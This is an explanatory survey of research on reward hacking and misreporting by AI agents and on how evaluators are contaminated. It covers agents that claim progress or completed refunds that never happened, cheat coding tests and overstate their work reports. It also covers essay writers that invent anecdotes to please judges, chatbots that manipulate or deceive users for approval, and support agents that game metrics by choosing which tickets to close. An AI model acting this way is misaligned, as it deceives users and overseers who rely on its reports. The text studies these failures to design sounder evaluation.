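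Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared these options by giving the same agent the same site and tools and changing only the evaluator and its feedback. This directly tests system-owned state, because the signup count comes from a program that the agent cannot write to or instruct. The paper is a preliminary draft on a pilot with one agent model and three runs per evaluator, so the direction of its results deserves more weight than the exact figures.

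### Four features and a fixed crowd

The agent edits a small site that consists of a landing page, a list of steps for signing up, and marketing text. Its goal is to get as many signups as possible. The visitors are simulated. After each change, a simulator extracts four features from the site: whether the page has a clear call to action (such as a "Sign up" button), how much data it loads, how many steps a visitor has to complete, and how long the text is. It then calculates the probability that a visitor signs up,

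p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z is a weighted sum of the four features, and applies p to a fixed group of visitors. The group's random numbers stay the same throughout a run. One way to picture this is that each visitor carries a fixed number between 0 and 1 and signs up if p is higher. Luck therefore can't make a harmful change look like an improvement.

A run has six rounds. In each round the agent proposes a change, and the evaluator accepts or rejects it. An accepted change becomes part of the site. After a rejection, the system restores the last accepted version and gives the agent the reason. A separate monitor records the effect on signups in every run, whichever evaluator is in charge. Park and Choi compared three evaluators:

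- **Self-report** accepts a change if the agent edited the files and explained why the change is an improvement.
- **The model judge** is a stronger language model than the agent. It reads the agent's summary, the full files, a list of the changes, and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence and reject by default, and warn it that decorative additions can bloat a page and reduce signups.
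- **The signup count** accepts a change only if the simulator counts more signups than before. The agent receives the numbers along with the verdict.

### Keeping the agent away from the count

Park and Choi set three conditions on the data behind the count. The agent must not be able to write to it, an independent process must produce it, and it must be impossible to verify from the agent's transcript alone. The first two conditions make the count system-owned. The third adds no protection but makes the comparison informative, because a judge that could find the answer in the transcript would not need the simulator.

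The agent and the simulator run in separate containers, on two networks with no route between them. The agent can use the internet, which it needs to call its language model. The simulator stores the signup counts inside its own container. The containers share only the folder that holds the site, which the simulator can read but not change.

Before each run, a trusted program on the host computer checks that the agent's container is separated from the simulator's. The simulator's container serves a secret string over its network, and the host program fetches it. The agent's container then tries to fetch the string from the same address and must fail. It must also be unable to find the stored counts among its own files. Without the host's successful fetch, the agent's failure might only mean that the server was down. The run starts only if every check passes. In every round, the system searches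 the agent's output and files for the secret string and stops the run if it finds it, but it never did.

The check covers network routes and file access but not every possible attack. For example, Park and Choi note that the agent might be able to affect what the simulator reads by putting a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another file) in the shared folder. The separation held during ordinary work, but they did not encourage the agent to attack the evaluator and kept the simulator isolated in every run, so the experiment can't show how much tampering the separation prevented.

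The simulator still takes as input something the agent wrote, the page. In the notation score = *E*(*r*(*w*)), the page is the work *w*. When the score is based on signups, *r* shows the page to simulated visitors and counts how many sign up. When it is based on self-report, *r* is the agent's description of its change. The agent can influence the signup count, but as far as the checks show, only by changing the page, which is its job. The count therefore has the advantage of measuring the work instead of relying on the agent's account of it. In real systems, an agent often has other, indirect ways to influence the records.

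### Improvement claimed in every round

The main experiment had 54 rounds, with three runs of six rounds for each of the three evaluators. The agent claimed an improvement in every round, but the monitor measured no gain in 30 of them (56%). Since the agent made the same claim for good and bad changes, the evaluator could not use it to tell them apart. Park and Choi call the resulting failure a "progress mirage", in which the system keeps recording progress while the outcome stagnates or gets worse.

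The signups in this table are averages over three runs, which started from an average of 33.3. The other figures follow from the published rates:

| Evaluator | Changes accepted | Changes without a gain, wrongly accepted | Real gains, wrongly rejected | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 18 of 18 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Model judge | 9 of 18 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
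| Signup count | 8 of 18 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Two of the rows provide less evidence than they seem to. An evaluator that accepts only measured gains can't accept a loss, so its final result always equals its best. Self-report accepts every change by design, provided the agent keeps making changes and defending them, so it serves as a baseline for what happens when nobody checks. The measured findings are how often the agent's changes failed and how well the model judge could identify the failures.

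Under self-report, average signups fell by 19% from their best level, and Park and Choi saw a decline in all three runs. The first run went like this:

| Round | Change | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 33 |
| 1 | Removed two signup steps | 47 |
| 2 | New headline and a clear call to action | 95 |
| 3 | Removed a verification step | 104 |
| 4 | Added text about other people using the service | 98 |
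| 5 | Added an email field to the landing page | 97 |
| 6 | Added a quote from a named customer | 91 |

Fixing the site's obvious faults helped a lot. The agent then tried standard marketing techniques, which put off the simulated visitors. If changes had been kept only when they raised the signup count, the site would have stayed at 104 signups until the agent found a version that got more.

The model judge accepted nine changes, and four of them (44%) reduced signups. It also rejected three of the eight real gains (37.5%). Park and Choi had registered the hypothesis that the share of accepted changes that brought no gain would differ by at most 5 percentage points between a strong judge and the signup count. The difference was 44 points, so they rejected the hypothesis.

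The paper's discussion treats the judge as about as bad as self-report, which fits the results poorly. The judge stopped six of the ten changes that brought no gain, whereas self-report stopped none. But an evaluator that picked nine of the 18 changes at random would include at least five of the eight real gains about 32% of the time. With so few rounds, it is hard to tell whether the judge had any skill at this task.

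Park and Choi also changed their definition of a wrong acceptance. The draft plan counted only accepted changes with an effect of exactly zero. By that definition all three evaluators score 0%, because every accepted change that failed to help did some damage. Counting harmful changes as well is reasonable, and they report the results under both definitions. However, they had not formally frozen their plan before the pilot, and they describe the measurement as exploratory.

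### What the judge could not know

The judge saw the whole site, so it could have worked out the page size, text length and number of steps, but not how the simulated visitors would react to them. In one round, it accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because it predicted the design would make signing up easier, and signups fell by 23. It approved a short text about other users above the signup button, and signups fell by 10. It also rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, although they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

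One of the judge's rejections was arguably right. The agent had removed the email verification step, which added 7 signups. The judge objected that this would merely inflate the number of unverified signups. If the site's owner wants real users, the signup count is a poor measure.

Park and Choi conclude that the judge's problem was lack of access to the outcome, and that a better judge would not have solved it. More exactly, the judge lacked the rule that turns the page's features into signups. With the simulator's formula and weights, it could presumably have estimated each change's effect from the files. Nobody has such a formula for real visitors, so companies show pages to people and count signups. The pilot used one judge model with a single call per verdict, so it is weak evidence for a claim about all judges.

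### Verdicts without numbers

The signup count might have helped both by letting the evaluator keep the right changes and by giving the agent numbers that suggested better ideas. To separate these effects, Park and Choi ran three more runs in which the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted its change. The final signups were 122, 104 and 104, an average of 110.0. In the earlier runs, where the agent saw the numbers, they were 130, 117 and 92, an average of 113.0.

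A difference of 3 is small compared with the variation between individual runs. The share of changes that produced no gain was also similar, at 50% without the numbers and 56% with them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting the right changes, although a moderate effect of the numbers could easily go undetected in three runs.

Another reason to withhold the numbers is that they reveal details of the scoring. Park and Choi warn that over a long period an agent could work out the simulator's weights from the change in signups after each edit. A yes or no reveals much less, so an operator can reduce leakage by returning only the verdict. This should do little harm if these runs are representative.

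### When success is visible in the files

Park and Choi also needed a case where their explanation predicts that the judge will do well. In their boundary task, the site has to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The score is the number of requirements met. Every evaluator received the list of requirements, and the files contain everything needed to check them.

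This time, the same judge accepted every change that raised the score and rejected every change that didn't. In an earlier version of the experiment, when it saw only part of the files, 17% of the changes it accepted had brought no gain. The errors disappeared after Park and Choi gave it the complete files, the list of changes and its own past verdicts. Self-report still failed, because half of the changes accepted on the agent's own account left the score unchanged. Once the site met all five requirements, the agent kept polishing the wording and adding placeholder text, and reported these edits as progress too.

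This result makes it harder to argue that Park and Choi rigged the setup against judges that read. But the two tasks differ in more than how visible success is. Checking five listed items is easier than predicting how people will behave, and the useless edits in the boundary task did no harm that a judge could overlook. The result shows that a judge can be reliable when it has the scoring rule and a short text with all the relevant facts.

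Coding can come close to this situation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where they could easily cheat by copying the expected answers into their programs or editing the test files. A model judge read the problem and the final program, but not the agent's report. Stored answers in a program look suspicious regardless of what the agent says about them.

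On the 145 clearly posed problems, GPT-5 as judge missed no known cheating and wrongly flagged one honest program. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. The comparison covered 308 submissions from two agents, but human reviewers confirmed only 12 cases of cheating, and only four of those were on clearly posed problems. The reviewers didn't read every program that the detectors left unflagged, so some cheating may have gone unnoticed.

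The judges did worse on the nine remaining problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. GPT-5 missed two cases there and wrongly flagged two programs, although people could reasonably disagree about most of these verdicts. Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complex goals.

Their study also includes cases where reading the code worked better than running tests. They hid some tests from the agents and ran them at the end. In three cases, Claude Code wrote a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests without solving the problem in general. The fault was visible in the code, but the tests never triggered it.

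### Judges that believe a confident ending

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that judges can also fail when the relevant facts are available to them. He studied false success, where an agent claims to have completed a task but the recorded state shows that it hasn't. For instance, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone through, but the database contains no such refund. The false statement here goes to a customer, unlike the invented test log in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

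Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks that a program grades by checking the final database. In 9,876 runs the agents failed 1,730 times, and 616 of those failures (36%) were false successes. Advani then had five language models judge a sample of runs under five different sets of instructions. He scored them by AUROC, here the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1. No combination of model and instructions exceeded 0.65.

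Giving the judges the complete task specification hardly helped. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.640 in its best run without it. Advani writes that "judges do not lack information, they fail to use it". Moving the evidence to where the judge can read it was enough for five requirements on a small site but not for long customer conversations, which limits Park and Choi's explanation.

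Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. When he compared false successes with failures that the agent had admitted, AUROC fell to between 0.18 and 0.30, well below guessing, because the judges rated the honest agents as more suspicious. Training agents on such verdicts would reward them for hiding failure. But confident language can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge still reached only 0.605 when everything the agent said was removed, leaving the customer's requests and the tool results.

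A simple detector based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge's ranking. But half of the detector's warnings were false alarms, and it relies on wording that an agent could change. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, roughly 20–25% of verdicts changed, for both the detector and the judges.

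Coding agents also overstate their work in their reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims by type, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstate what the work achieved. These figures cover only reports already known to be unfaithful, so they don't show how often agents overstate. In one case the agent had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. After two tests passed, it reported that all tasks were complete, but under one condition its code stopped before creating the indexes.

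One remedy is to give the judge access to the environment the agent worked in. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that only read a record of the agent's work with judges that could also query the database, open the files or search the web. Access raised the average F1 score, which reflects both missed successes and false approvals on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.13, to 0.72. That still leaves many wrong verdicts. Judges with tools can also disregard the evidence they find. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a false note from a supposed expert overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts.

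Removing the opportunity for false claims may work better than detecting them. Advani found that false successes made up 45–48% of failures in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani doesn't claim that the checking caused the difference, because the study had only one domain where the customer could check, and that domain may differ in other ways.

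### From simulated visitors to real ones

Park and Choi chose the simulator's weights themselves, and with other weights the agent's marketing ideas might have worked. They accept that the size of the effect depends on this choice but defend the effect's direction. They cite research on online experiments which found that roughly two-thirds of the ideas that experts find plausible either fail to improve the measured outcome or make it worse.

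Some evidence suggests that model judges have the same trouble with real audiences. An A/B test shows two versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to pick the winners of 330 past A/B tests from screenshots. Its agreement with the outcomes, corrected for chance, was 0.141 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the tests with statistically significant results, it was 0.108, which is consistent with guessing. The more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better in a comparison on 159 tests. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells this kind of prediction, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

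*Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, points the other way. It tested a model that the company had trained further on browsing records. The model simulated 1,000 shoppers for each version of a page and correctly classified 267 of 318 past tests (84.0%), compared with 196 (61.6%) for the best general-purpose model. The new version had won 137 of the tests, so always giving the same answer would have scored at most 57%. The company was testing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, a judge with enough data about the audience could screen changes without live visitors, although the data would still have to come from measuring what people do.

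Real signups are also noisy and slow to arrive. Suppose 1,000 people see each version of a page, and a change lowers the expected signups from 100 to 94. The worse version would get more signups by chance nearly a third of the time, and an evaluator that accepts any measured gain would keep it. Park and Choi removed this problem by giving their simulated visitors fixed random numbers. For real sites, they suggest accounting for statistical uncertainty before accepting a change, which requires more visitors or more time.

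Park and Choi's only evidence from a live service is the case that prompted their experiment. An agent ran for about six weeks on a consumer website and judged its own progress by whether each round had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 rounds it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation and counted that as a new analysis. When the operators made acceptance depend on outcomes and had a separate program check them, the agent switched from writing analyses to releasing changes in the next few rounds. Park and Choi don't treat this as proof of cause, because it is one anonymous deployment with nothing to compare it to.

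## Essays and social media posts whose earlier versions change the judge

The simulated visitors in the signup experiment followed the same rule in every round, regardless of earlier versions of the page, but other evaluators can be influenced by what they have already seen. A language model scoring the fourth draft of an essay may still have the first three in its context, and someone who has followed an account for a year may now want different posts than they did at first. An agent's earlier work can then raise its later scores by changing how the evaluator judges new work, even if the agent has no access to the evaluator's files.

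### Essays revised for a model judge

In iterative self-refinement, a language model writes a draft, a judge criticizes it, and the writer revises it. The judge is often the same model with different instructions. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. In each round, the judge gave feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the writer produced a new draft. After five rounds, each essay had six versions, including the original. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another, and neither model's parameters changed.

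The researchers compared scores from three sources, all using the same rubric:

- The online judge ran the revision loop, with earlier drafts and feedback in its context.
- The offline judge was the same model, but it saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the revisions.
- The human raters were 23 people with a background in the humanities. Three of them graded each essay, and nobody graded two drafts from the same run.

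With GPT-3.5, the online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Of the four qualities in the rubric, only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the online judge and the human raters.

One of the published examples is a student's story about leading a school choral speaking team. Over six versions, GPT-3.5 raised the story's score for style from 5 to 8 and for depth from 6 to 8. The later revisions mostly added general reflections on leadership at the end, and one cut the student's closing joke. In a GPT-4 example, the judge's feedback included a request for personal anecdotes. The writer made up a lonely semester at college, even though the essay was for a college application, and the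 score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

The score *E*(*r*(*w*)) becomes *E*(*r*(*w*), *h*) for the online judge, whose input contains the current essay and a history *h* of earlier drafts and comments. Removing *h* brings the score back close to the human score. This counts as indirect contamination under the earlier test of correcting the record and scoring again, although nobody intended it and the judge wrote half of the history.

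The amount of history doesn't explain the effect. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see, which gave four settings and 92 runs per model. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

| Rounds the writer sees | Rounds the judge sees | Gap between online judge and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | clear |
| 3 | 3 | clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | not statistically significant |
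| 3 | 1 | not statistically significant |

A judge that saw three rounds while the writer saw one had more history than a judge in the first row, but its scores did not differ significantly from people's. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way, so the writer makes changes that the judge wrongly rewards. The offline judge is also the same model and was not misled, so a weakness common to both copies can't be the whole explanation. The table is limited evidence because each row covers only 23 essays, and the comparisons that found no significant gap could have missed a real one.

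The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and people did tend to rate its later drafts higher. Both models are several generations old, so the study shows that the effect can occur but is weak evidence of how large it is today.

### What a fresh context leaves open

An operator can easily start the judge in a new context for every draft. The offline scores suggest that this would help, but the offline judge only graded drafts that the writer had revised for a different judge. In every version of the loop, the judge saw at least one earlier round. The study therefore doesn't show how accurate a fresh judge would remain if the writer kept revising to raise its scores.

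A writer can learn what a judge overrates even if the judge has no memory. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which an optimizer revised a model's standing instructions. After one revision, a judge accepted 80.0% of the model's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the model's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, explains that the judge weighted certain keywords heavily and that the optimizer had the model begin every explanation with boilerplate full of them.

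This is gaming, since the judge read accurate input and scored it badly. It can also spread further than the essay problem. Wahi points out that a misleading explanation in one refinement loop may affect one answer, while a bad instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. But people can at least inspect the prompt and roll it back.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes another weakness that was fixed. During training, a judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. It often gave full marks to every answer to a question, so the scores no longer separated good answers from bad ones. The researchers regraded the answers with new instructions, which told the judge not to give credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as satisfied. This rules out empty assurances, but a quotation only proves that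 the text is there, so the judge could still have quoted the invented college semester as support.

### Posts revised for engagement

In another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging to an audience of simulated people. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity, which the model's measure of success left out. Jane Pan and colleagues distinguish this from their own result on essays, where the judge and the human raters disagreed about the same rubric. An audience with a fixed taste for harsh tweets could produce the tweet result, so it's better evidence of a badly chosen measure than of a changed judge.

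El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report figures for a similar setup, but they trained the models' parameters instead of leaving them fixed. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of posts about 1,024 news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 readers with different personalities, and the models were trained on the post most readers preferred. In one version, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked posts about another 1,024 articles for disinformation.

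| Model, trained on choices and comments | Wins against its untrained version | Posts with disinformation, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation for Qwen, which is about 32 more posts out of 1,024. Llama's disinformation fell by 28.9%, so training for engagement doesn't always make posts less truthful. However, both models encouraged harmful behaviour more often after training. In a related task, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so at least some of what pleased the simulated audience also pleased people.

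### Pleasing readers, replacing them or changing them

A real audience can change in response to what it reads. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by learning to predict users better, driving away users who are hard to predict, or making users' interests more predictable.

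Suppose an account has 100 readers, 80 moderates and 20 partisans. Everyone clicks on 40% of calm posts. Moderates click on 10% of harsh posts and partisans on 90%. The account can raise its click rate in three ways:

| What happens | Readers left | Click rate | Clicks per post | Click rate among 100 new readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts, as at the start | 80 moderates, 20 partisans | 40% | 40 | 40% |
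| The calm posts get better | 80 moderates, 20 partisans | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| Harsh posts drive away 70 moderates | 10 moderates, 20 partisans | 63% | 19 | 26% |
| Harsh posts turn 50 moderates into partisans | 30 moderates, 70 partisans | 66% | 66 | 26% |

The better posts please the existing readers. When moderates leave, a different set of readers now judges the posts, though nobody has changed their mind. This change is visible in the total number of clicks, which falls from 40 to 19. When moderates become partisans, the total rises, and only a comparison with new readers shows that the posts have become less appealing to the original kind of audience. If the readers' clicks are the evaluation, the agent changes the evaluator itself in this last case, as direct tampering would, but it does so by publishing posts, which is its job.

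Harsh posts lower the click rate to 26% at first and bring more clicks only once the audience has changed. An algorithm that optimizes only for the next click should therefore avoid them. Krueger and colleagues found that this protection can fail. In a simple test, agents built to maximize only the immediate reward could give up 0.5 points now to gain 1 point at the next step. Ordinarily, they almost never did. But many did when the researchers trained a large population and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. This selection favoured agents that happened to give up points early, even though no single agent was learning to plan ahead.

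Their toy news recommender behaved similarly. Selection made its predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster, and usually only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built both kinds of change into the simulation, so the result shows what learning methods do with such an opportunity, not how easily real readers change. The result still matters for the myopic agents in the Unlock Door and Camera Dropbox experiments, because if a company runs several versions of such an agent and keeps the one with the best figures after a month, this choice may bring back the long-term incentive that the training removed.

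Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner gave up reward, the next one to arrive would benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near normal levels in most settings, but it didn't work well in the news recommender.

### Training on users' approval

Chatbot developers can train directly on thumbs-up ratings, which makes every user an evaluator. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users. The model learned a different way to get approval in each of four settings:

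- On political questions, it agreed strongly with the user, however extreme the view.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. They couldn't see the error, so they gave it a good rating.
- In conversations like therapy, it encouraged harmful habits in the users who would reward this and gave the others proper advice. It learned to pick these users out even when they were only 2% of the total.
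- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave its later replies higher ratings.

The false booking is indirect contamination of a human judge because it changes what the user believes but not what they want. In the therapy setting, the model chooses which users to please by agreeing with them, but it keeps all its users, unlike the account that loses its moderates. The advice setting comes closest to changing what a person wants, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

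Standard tests can miss selective behaviour. On benchmarks for flattery and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies in the booking task, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking. All the users were simulated, so these results show what training on exploitable ratings can produce, but not how many real people would give such ratings.

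Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a test with real users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji, and then trained Llama 3 70B on a mixture of that prediction, helpfulness and safety. Users were randomly split between three versions:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
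|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes in several replies in a row. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. If the same ratio held in the live test, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 additional hearts per 100,000 replies. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone, and it's harder to decide whether that tone is reward hacking or what users like.

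Developers disagree about how far to trust such signals. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that feedback from real users reduces reward hacking because it reflects their preferences directly. In live tests of its video recommender, training on user feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model. But a rise in watch time doesn't show whether the recommendations improved or the viewers changed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in production, rejects models of user signals as a direct training target. The chatbots' developers found that users often give no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, but give one to the final answer or the closing pleasantries. The developers use the signals only as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

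### When the evaluator is a person

The two general defences don't work well when the judge is a person. A company can keep every rating in a system-owned log, but the log will accurately record an opinion that the agent may have changed. The company also can't restore a person from a saved copy, the way a benchmark restores its test files.

A company can freeze its model of people's reactions. Han and colleagues trained their reward model on past heart reactions, so the chatbot couldn't get more reward during training by changing its users. As with the recommender in *Agent Incentives*, this protection would end if the company retrained the reward model on users the chatbot had already influenced. Even without retraining, the chatbot could get more reward by saying goodbye, because the reward model scores goodbyes highly.

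Another option is to use raters who have had no contact with the agent. The human raters of the essays came close, since none had seen an earlier draft from the same run, and the last column of the click table uses the same idea. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses, though it can still exploit weaknesses that most people share. Outside raters also need the right evidence. Someone who reads the conversation about the failed booking will be deceived just like the user unless they also see the tool's error message.

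New raters can also be too conservative. Krueger and colleagues note that people's preferences sometimes change for good reasons, such as a sound argument. If an account has taught its readers to enjoy more difficult articles, newcomers may rate those articles poorly even though its regular readers have gained something. The comparison shows that the readers have changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change was good.

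Delaying the judgement helps when the judge learns the truth in the meantime. A traveller who rates the assistant after the departure date knows whether the ticket existed. Han and colleagues checked whether users who gave more hearts on their first day were still active 8 to 14 days later. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, and people may return to a chatbot for reasons other than its usefulness. The researchers also caution that very long-term signals are much harder to model. Delay doesn't help when what someone wants has changed lastingly, because the changed person will still approve later.

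A control group can show what a new version causes if the company measures the right outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the new version, while some expert testers felt that it behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, but began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The test had a proper control group, but its measures included the kind of approval that the update had trained the model to win.

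A company would have to test separately for changed tastes. It could keep a random group of readers on the old version for several months, then show them and the readers on the new version the same posts. In the click example, readers who had become partisans would click on 90% of the harsh posts, while similar readers in the control group would click on 10%. The company would have to include everyone it had originally assigned, even those who had stopped reading, because otherwise moderates leaving would look like moderates becoming partisans. The comparison would understate the change if the groups talked to each other or if the old version had already influenced both.

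## A support desk: finding which records the agent can influence

A company usually judges a support agent by several records, including customer ratings. If the company wants its evaluator to read only system-owned state, it has to work out which of these records qualify. Checking database permissions isn't enough, because an agent can influence many records that it has no permission to edit.

The support desk and its figures are invented. As before, the agent solves 60 of 100 tickets. It can send messages to customers, write notes on a ticket, mark a ticket "resolved" (which closes it), and request a refund from the payment system. The evaluator combines six records into a monthly score.

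### Three questions about each record

For every record the evaluator reads, the operator asks who writes it, at whose request, and from what other data:

| Record | Who writes it | At whose request | From what other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket status | the agent | its own | its own judgement |
| Closing time | the ticket system | the agent's, when it closes the ticket | the system clock |
| Customer survey | the customer | the survey tool's, once the agent closes the ticket | the customer's experience, including the agent's messages |
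| Refund ledger | the payment system | the agent's | the amount and recipient in the agent's request |
| Summary of the agent's notes | a separate language model | the evaluator's | the agent's notes |
| Repeat contacts | the ticket system | the customer's, by writing again | whether the earlier ticket is closed |

A check of write permissions would reject only the ticket status. The other five records look like system-owned state until the operator draws the flow of data, starting from the agent's tools:

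- agent → status → closing time
- agent → status → survey invitation → survey answers
- agent → status → count of repeat contacts
- agent → refund request → refund ledger
- agent → notes → summary
- agent → messages → customer → survey answers and repeat contacts

The agent has a path to each of the six records, and five of these paths go through one or two intermediate steps. As in a causal influence diagram, a path means only that the agent could influence a record, not that it does.

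The agent's real work has to affect the score, so the operator can't rule out a record just because the agent can influence it. The operator instead checks whether the agent could use each path to change the record without changing the number of solved tickets. Any path that allows this needs a repair.

Zheng and colleagues automate a similar search for benchmarks. Their tool, BenchShield, uses taint analysis, a security technique that labels data from an untrusted source and passes the label on to everything derived from it. BenchShield labels whatever the agent controls and follows the labels through a task's files and programs before any agent runs. It reports any path, other than the declared submission, through which the agent can influence the scoring. To test it on three benchmarks, human reviewers' findings from agents' runs served as the reference. Of the complete exploit chains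 that the reviewers had identified and that were detectable from the task files, BenchShield found 77–100%, and BenchJack, with its attack-writing switched off, found 23–94%.

### Records written at the agent's request

The agent can't edit the closing time, and the system's clock is accurate, but the agent decides when to close each ticket. Suppose the 60 solved tickets take 10 hours each, and the agent closes the other 40 after one hour without solving them. The average time to close falls from 10 hours to 6.4, although every timestamp is correct.

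The refund ledger is better evidence because the payment system adds an entry only when it sends money, and sending that money is the agent's task when a customer is owed a refund. However, the agent chooses the amount and the recipient. If the evaluator counts a refund ticket as solved whenever the ledger contains a payment, the agent can get every ticket counted by sending each customer $1. The evaluator has to compare the payment with the order record, which shows what the customer paid and which the agent can't change.

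Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a related case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the separate server that issues permissions had no matching approval. The confirmation isn't enough, because a logged click doesn't establish what the person agreed to, and the firm's policy requires an approval on that server that names the recipient and the attachment.

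The agent can influence the summary of its notes even though a separate model writes it. If the notes falsely report a fix, an accurate summary will repeat the claim. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for protecting agents' memory, gives derived data only as much authority as its least authoritative input. By that rule, the summary deserves no more trust than the agent's own account.

### Surveys that only some customers receive

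Customers write the survey answers themselves, but the survey tool contacts them only after their ticket closes. The agent therefore influences who answers. Suppose 90% of customers with solved tickets are satisfied, compared with 20% of the others, and everyone who receives a survey answers it. If all 100 customers receive one, satisfaction is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%.

If the agent leaves the 40 unsolved tickets open, only the other 60 customers receive a survey. Satisfaction is then 90%, even though no customer has changed their mind and nobody has altered an answer.

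The count of repeat contacts has the same weakness. Suppose 20 of the 40 customers with unsolved problems are still writing to the desk a week after their first message. If their old tickets are closed, the system opens new ones and counts 20 repeat contacts, but if the old tickets are still open, it adds the messages to them and counts none.

| Record | Agent closes all 100 tickets | Agent closes only the 60 solved tickets | System chooses whom to survey and count |
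|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 62% | 90% | about 62% |
| Repeat contacts | 20 | 0 | 20 |

An honest agent also leaves unsolved tickets open, so it gets the misleading 90% without trying to. This can make a worse agent look better. A second agent that solves 80 tickets and closes all 100 scores only 76% on satisfaction, although it helped 20 more people.

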